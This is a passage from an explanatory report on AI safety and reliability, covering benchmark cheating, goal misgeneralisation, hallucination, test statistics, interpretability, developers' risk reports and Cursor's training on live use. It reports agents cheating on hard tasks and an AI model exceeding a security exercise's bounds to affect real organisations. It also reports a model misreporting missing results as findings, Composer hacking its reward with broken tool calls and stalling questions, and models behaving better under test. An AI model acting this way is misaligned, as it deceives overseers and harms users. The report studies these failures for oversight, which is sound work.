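METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that assessment, reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. At that rate, an apparent success rate of 50% on hard tasks would mean an honest success rate of only 42%. The 16% figure probably overstates how often agents cheat in everyday work, because honest success is harder to achieve on difficult tasks.

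Cheating also makes safety harder to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It is hard to tell whether training improved the model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks. A better benchmark helps until training begins to reward gaming it too.

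### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), partly with a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps through a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the far right" led to the same actions. When the experimenters moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

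That skill distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence in a new setting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters, using an agent that plans with two learned models. One predicts the outcome of each action, and the other estimates how good that outcome would be. Better predictions make the agent more competent, which normally makes it more reliable. But if its estimates of what is good are wrong, better predictions also make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

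CoinRun agents became much more likely to go for the coin when the experimenters moved it in even a few per cent of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks at why a small number of such levels may not always be enough. Suppose the coin is out of place in 1 of every 1,000 training levels, and collecting it is worth 1 point. An agent that always runs to the right loses at most 0.001 points on average. Training never reaches a perfect score, so it can easily produce this agent.

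The 2025 paper instead proposes training against the worst case by minimising the agent's largest regret across levels. Regret in a level is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. The agent that runs to the right has a regret of 1 in the unusual level, however rare that level is, so minimising the largest regret strongly favours correcting its behaviour. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In simple grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, although they did not always find the best policy.

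This result is encouraging, but the method would be hard to apply to current language models. It needs a set of possible situations that includes those where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, which is easy to provide in a grid world and very hard for an assistant that people can ask anything. It is also difficult to establish that a language model has learned a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, answered questions about how to commit crimes because it had learned a wrong goal, but a reward that favoured answering everything would have produced the same answers.

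### Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

Language models sometimes make up facts, a failure usually called hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

Kalai and colleagues trace some model errors to training on text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never has little basis for getting it right. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this training should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This can happen even if the text contains no errors.

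This accounts for the mistakes but not for the confidence, since a model could learn to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues trace the confidence to grading. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that has a probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so guessing never costs it anything. They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. The expected score from guessing is then

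p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% likely to be right.

Alongside the paper, OpenAI published two of its models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model scores 2 points higher. If each correct answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer subtracts 1, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4. Confident guessing can therefore be seen as closely related to reward hacking, because scoring on accuracy alone rewards it even though users do not want it.

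Mathematical results on hallucination depend on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) uses an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that defines a fact as any statement the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's errors. Proofs in this framework are about how far a model departs from its sources, which matters to users only to the extent that the sources are reliable.

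### What clean tests can establish

All of these failures can survive testing, and it is possible to calculate how much a run of clean tests does establish. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, and testers choose n cases independently. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

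(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes 3,000 such tests to support "below 1 in 1,000", and 3 million to support "below 1 in a million". A service that handles a million requests a day could pass 3,000 tests and still fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

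The bound holds only if the testers draw their cases from real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests leave out, and the system fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit that 3,000 failure-free tests seemed to establish. Testers also have to recognise failures, and if they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Deliberately difficult tests are good for finding failures, but they cannot provide the bound because they are not a sample of real use.

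Repeating a test also matters, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may fail on only some attempts at the same task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a team that ran the exercise only five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

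The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software. But an engineer who can read a narrow tool's code can often argue that thousands of untested inputs follow the same path as a tested one, and formal verification can sometimes prove it. That kind of argument is much harder to make for a learned model. For example, the 50 image models' nearly identical test scores did not predict how they would handle pixelated pictures.

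### Consistent and erratic failures

If a capable model fails in the same way every time, testers have a good chance of finding the failure, but it may also mean that the model is steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the errors of current models are consistent. They ran each model at least 30 times per question, and split its error into two parts:

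error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

For coding tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a test in 8 of 10 attempts, its average squared error on that test is 0.2. Its average result is 0.8 instead of 1, so bias² is 0.2², or 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is variance. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, here 0.16/0.2, or 80%. A model that fails the test every time has an error-incoherence of zero.

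The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on coding tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more erratic but about as accurate.

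Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make more erratic ones on the hardest questions, though this second trend was noisy. Combining several answers reduced the share of error that was erratic. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like a system determinedly pursuing a wrong goal, and conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals deserves relatively more attention.

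There are two reasons to be careful with that prediction. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is the pass rate, as the example shows, so a model that improves from never passing to usually passing becomes more "incoherent" by definition. This weakens the comparison between small and large models, but it doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts, where accuracy was similar. The measure is also a proportion, so it can be high for a model that makes few errors, most of them erratic, but still makes some that are consistent and dangerous.

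Behaviour that looks erratic may also have a regular cause. In the British exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of the runs. It might do so nearly every time a particular opportunity comes up, with that opportunity coming up in only a fifth of the runs. Counting outcomes is not enough to tell whether this is the explanation or the model is erratic even when given the same opportunity.

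On present evidence, capable models fail mostly erratically on long and difficult tasks. But the experiments used models from 2025 and tasks with known right answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a newer model might have a stable wrong goal that rarely affects its actions. When a model can act, erratic failures are no less harmful than consistent ones. A majority vote removes one wrong answer from five attempts at a sum, but it cannot restore a customer's files after one of five agents deletes them.

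### Looking inside the network

Inspecting a model's internals could in principle settle questions that tests leave open. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Neurons are the natural parts to study. Each one combines many inputs into one number and "fires" when that number is large. In the late 2010s researchers found neurons that seemed to fire for several unrelated things. One well-known neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition, and began training second models to separate the concepts mixed together in the first.

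In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to find some of those examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. His "working hypothesis" is that networks are much more orderly than they seemed. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that roughly 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different tools and definitions, and Cammarata accepts that the newer figure depends on what researchers count as "one thing".

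Other work supports part of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported in January that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features that second models extract. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Its effect on the output is the same in both cases, though it seems to have two unrelated jobs when judged only by the texts that make it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

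Goodfire tested its case on a newer model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, which is easier than telling them from similar passages that don't. When the researchers switched off a neuron and had the second model imitate its strong activations from the description alone, the imitation recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored.

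The objections are mostly about scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token, because it has far more of them. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

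Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are less contradictory than they look, because someone might know what most neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them together lead an agent to delete a file. Safety depends mainly on understanding how neurons act together, and the results there are useful but modest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. The study also found that most of the methods it examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A test of the model's answers alone could easily have missed this.

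Researchers have learned more about models' internals, but models' written reasoning has become weaker evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as one reason the interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to catching and explaining bad behaviour in current models. The criticism that neural networks are black boxes is weaker than it was in 2023, but nobody can yet inspect a leading model's weights and rule out a particular failure.

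### Whether developers can rule out misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

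Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It says that two of these four lines of evidence make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but these may share a weakness. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that this may happen more often than it believes.

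METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

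Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and did not test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR states that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model, even if training and monitoring stay as good as they are. Cotra argues that there is still no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not yet make standardised risk claims that outsiders could check.

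## Systems built for many tasks

The builders of a narrow system choose its task in advance. AECL knew what its radiation machine was for, even though it got the software wrong. With a general system, the user chooses the task and can type or attach anything, so a company that releases a chatbot does not know whether the next user will want a poem or a tax calculation. The range of tasks a system can attempt is separate from how well it does them, since a general system may do everything badly and some narrow ones outperform every human.

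Generality affects how systems fail in two ways. Testers cannot list everything people will do with a general system. Many organisations may also use the same model, so one flaw can affect all of them.

### General-purpose models and "Levels of AGI"

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many other products. It does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range or how well the model must do them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Computation is fairly easy to count but doesn't measure breadth or skill, so the Commission makes exceptions for models that pass the threshold but do only one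 job, such as transcribing speech.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. An "Emerging" system at least equals an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the skill, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version.

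A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple code, but only "Emerging" overall because it was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. That rating is long out of date. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer.

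Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, so classifying systems as either "narrow" or "general" is too coarse. They propose a scale with six levels, from no ability to the full range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is at the level for systems that do a single task. A Waymo driverless car is one level higher because driving involves a set of related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 is one level above that because it works across different domains.

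The finer scale makes it easier to compare a car with a chatbot, but it still depends on counting domains, and there is no agreed list of domains. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks should count and how many a system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts from Google DeepMind's scale and finds that existing tests still do not cover the full range of human cognition.

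### The spreadsheet as a hard case

Four familiar systems show where these definitions work and where they struggle.

| System | What it does | General-purpose model under the AI Act? | Place in *Levels of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Chooses chess moves | No | Narrow, superhuman |
| AlphaFold | Predicts the shapes of proteins | No | Narrow, superhuman |
| Spreadsheet | Any calculation a user can write as formulas | No, since it is not an AI model | Not listed |
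| ChatGPT, as of 2023 | Responds to any request in text | Yes, through the model behind it | General, emerging |

Stockfish is clearly narrow, and AlphaFold is too, though a little less obviously. AlphaFold predicts only the shape that a given chain of amino acids folds into, and scientists can check its predictions against shapes measured in a laboratory. It accepts a vast range of proteins, and biologists use its predictions for many purposes, from designing drugs to studying disease, but having many possible inputs and uses is not enough to make a system general.

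People use spreadsheets for payrolls, seating plans and physics data, so a spreadsheet may serve as many purposes as a chatbot without being AI. Morris and colleagues give calculators as an example of narrow non-AI software, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, as an example of a general non-AI system. A spreadsheet works like a calculator but has a wide range of uses, like Mechanical Turk.

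A spreadsheet can handle many tasks, but its user has to break each one down into steps. To produce a payroll, for example, the user works out which sums and multiplications are needed and writes the formulas. The spreadsheet then carries out a fixed set of functions, each with its own specification. Its SUM function must return the same total whether the numbers are wages or wind speeds, so engineers can test it without knowing what anyone will add up. A chatbot takes a request in ordinary words and breaks the job down itself, and its developers cannot divide that work into functions and test each one separately.

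Even spreadsheets sometimes fail in uses their designers did not foresee. For years, Microsoft Excel turned SEPT2, the name of a human gene, into the date 2 September. This corrupted so many published data files that in 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed the gene SEPTIN2. The error came from one of the few Excel features that infer what the user means, whereas a chatbot does this for every request.

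### Testing without a list of tasks

Developers can't test even a narrow tool on every input, but they can list the kinds of request it will get, decide what counts as a right answer to each, and sample test cases accordingly. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish, for example, test each proposed version by having it play thousands of games against the current one to see which is stronger. A chatbot's developers have no such list, and competent people would disagree about the right answer to many requests, such as one for advice on a difficult letter.

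Morris and colleagues accept that it is "impossible to enumerate the full set of tasks" for a sufficiently general system. They suggest a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. They would treat a system that passes most of the benchmark, including the additions, as general at that level, because any failures testers had not found would be so unusual as to be "practically irrelevant".

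That rule is sensible for awarding a label but poor for safety. A service with a million requests a day will get unusual ones every day. Someone with an unusual need, such as a translator of a rare dialect, may run into the same failure repeatedly, and an attacker will look for failures. Even a sample of real requests goes out of date, because people change what they ask for as a model improves.

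### Uneven ability

A general model's skill at one task can be a poor guide to its skill at another, even within one workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents, working without human help, completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. These figures cover August to mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

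An average like 46% does little to help an engineer decide whether to hand over a particular job. A job may also need several skills. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on each of three steps and a 25% chance on the fourth, and the steps are independent, it completes all four about 21% of the time.

OpenAI's figures need careful interpretation. Serving code may be harder than watching a training run, and people might also fail at it more often. A task that needed human help may have needed only a small correction from an engineer. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October, so the rise may not reflect ability alone.

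The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks.

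An overall score can also hide a field in which the leading model trails another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier OpenAI model led the same index overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Epoch's previous round of tests, in October, used 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do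 it on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes their average results look worse than they would across a full working week, but it does not affect the unevenness among the remaining tasks.

The GPT-6 Astra example is surprising because a person who can design and run an experiment would usually notice that a fifth of the results were blank. People infer one ability from another whenever they hire or delegate, but this works less well for models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations of a model after seeing it answer one question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on too wide a range of questions.

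The models in that study are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But Mollick finds that the remaining gaps in their abilities no longer show up as simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. Users may therefore see fewer signs that a model has failed. They can't depend on asking the model to judge its own work instead, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

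Narrow systems can also perform unevenly. AlphaFold does poorly on proteins that have no fixed shape, but it attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, and biologists have learned which kinds of protein tend to get low scores. Because AlphaFold has only one task, biologists could work this out once and publish it for everyone.

### When separate checks fail together

Suppose 1,000 offices process the same kinds of form, and each office has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the rules for any given kind. If each office relies on its own clerk, about ten offices will get any given kind of form wrong. If every office uses the same model, and the model treats identical forms identically, about 99 in 100 kinds of form will be processed correctly everywhere, and the remaining one will be processed wrongly in all 1,000 offices. The average number of errors is the same in both cases.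 But when only ten offices make a mistake, the others can help correct it, whereas a mistake in all 1,000 at once may overwhelm everyone who could help.

Copies of a language model do not all fail identically, because their output is partly random. Ordinary software can also fail in many places at once, but a general-purpose model can fail in several industries at once, since the same model may draft contracts for a law firm and write code for a bank. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider highly specialised agents unlikely to cause trouble across several sectors because such agents lack this range of uses.

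A common defence is to add a second check. If each of two checkers misses 1 dangerous case in 1,000, and they miss cases independently, both miss the same one with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each checker's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a misleading phrase that neither recognises. With p for the chance that one checker misses a case, and β for the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss it is

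βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051,

or about 1 in 20,000. This is about 50 times worse than the independent figure, though still some 20 times better than a single checker. A third checker with the same weakness barely helps. Three independent checkers would all miss a case once in a billion, but the shared cause keeps the real figure at about 1 in 20,000. Halving the shared 5% would do far more good than adding another checker.

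Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, though engineers once hoped their failures would be independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested for independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each passed 200 acceptance tests, and the experimenters then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Professional programmers might have done better than students, but the programs failed together partly because some inputs were hard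 for everyone, and that would apply to professionals too.

Language models have a lot in common because they learn from much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models picking at random among the three wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

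The 60% measures how similar two models' errors are when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not an estimate of β. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. If the official answer is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one and be marked wrong together. This could explain part of the correlation among the most accurate models, which make fewer real errors, but probably not all of it.

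On this evidence, using a second checker from another company is better than using the same model twice, but the benefit may shrink as models improve. A model that grades another's work will also tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. A different kind of check shares fewer weaknesses with the model. For example, a proof checker will reject an invalid step however persuasive the model's explanation is.

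### Repairing a shared flaw

An advantage of relying on one model is that its provider can fix a flaw for everyone at once. When the model runs on the provider's own computers, replacing it there updates every product that depends on it. AECL's repairs, by contrast, had to reach each hospital separately, and Knight Capital's new code missed one server.

Wide use also reveals rare flaws sooner. A failure that occurs once in a million requests will occur about once a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. A hospital that ran its own system and made 100 requests a day would wait about 27 years on average to see it, and might not recognise it as part of a pattern.

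This argument is good when people can recognise the failure and its harm is small or reversible, as with a clumsy translation. It is weaker when the damage comes before anyone notices. The repair may also be difficult, because retraining a general model to fix one task can change its behaviour on others that nobody thought to retest. When companies run their own copies of a model from downloaded weights, the developer cannot replace those copies, and some may stay in use for years.

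A system that can send a repair to every machine can spread a new fault just as widely. On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. The company has since begun releasing such updates in stages, which slows every repair but limits how many customers a faulty one can reach.

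## Systems that change after they are deployed

Developers of most leading models fix the weights before release and leave them unchanged until the next version, so these models do not learn from each conversation between versions, although many people believe they do. Other parts of an AI product can change more often. An agent's notes, its tools and the steps it follows can change every day, and at least one company now updates its model's weights almost as often.

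### Frozen weights

Telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 magazine article from Transformer, explains that what a chatbot seems to remember about a user is only saved text. Companies may use conversations to train a later version, but they do that separately and test the result before releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model is frozen before evaluation, testers examine the same model that people later use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 683 papers, still described deployed models as largely static.

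Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after deployment. Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so careless updates could erase that too. Google's Titans design tries to avoid the problem by freezing the main model and adding a small memory network that updates its own weights as it runs. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could also sabotage the model by teaching it whatever they liked.

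People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as proof that users can corrupt a system that learns from them, but it is weak evidence for this. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay was soon posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Many of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", which involves no learning. Other offensive replies did not copy the user's words, so something else must also have gone wrong. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked, but never explained publicly whether users' messages had changed the underlying model. Tay is still good evidence that a public chatbot will attract people who want it to misbehave.

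### The four parts that can change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent's state as four parts: its model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task, an update rule produces the next state:

new state = f(old state, record of the task, feedback).

The record lists what the agent saw and did. The feedback may come from a user, an automatic test or the agent's assessment of its own work. The rule f can change one part of the agent without changing the others, so an agent with frozen weights can still change in three ways.

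| Part | Example of a change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training adjusts the weights | Reload an earlier copy of the weights |
| Memory | The agent saves a note about what a user prefers | Delete the note and anything the agent later based on it |
| Tools | The agent writes a small program and keeps it for later jobs | Remove the program everywhere the agent has reused it |
| Workflow | The agent adds a step that compares several draft answers | Restore the earlier sequence of steps |

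Chen and colleagues use the same four parts but divide the update into stages. The agent proposes several changes, selects one that seems useful, and saves it. They stress that a change that is useful in one task may not be safe to reuse in others.

The European Commission considers an AI system adaptive if self-learning can later lead it to give a different result for the same input. A frozen model without a memory is not adaptive by this test, because the probabilities behind its answers stay the same. An agent that keeps notes is adaptive if the notes count as part of the system. Because a single different answer could be due to chance, an engineer applying the test has to repeat the request many times on two different days and compare how often each kind of answer occurs.

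The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to a model's weights. It argues that someone can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This distinction is useful for deciding how to repair a system, but less useful for predicting whether it will fail, because agents with frozen weights have become much less safe through their notes alone.

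### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor, which makes an editor for programmers, trains models on the behaviour of the people who use them and releases new versions several times a day. It started with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, a suggestion that the user rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

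0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model scores best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

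In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. Cursor puts the current version into the product and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it.
2. Software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
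4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release up to 33 versions a week. Speed matters because feedback on an old version describes behaviour that the current version may no longer show. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the newer model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

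Composer also learned to hack its reward. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Failing a task could earn a negative reward but a broken tool call could not, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Asking is often the right thing to do, so no single question would have looked suspicious, but Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses containing edits had begun to drop sharply, and it changed the reward.

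Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that the cheating is also more likely to be caught. A simulated test records a higher score when the model cheats, while real users complain when their work isn't done. This is a fair point about failures that users notice quickly, but Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole that someone discovers six months later can earn the same reward as sound code.

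### The misevolution experiments

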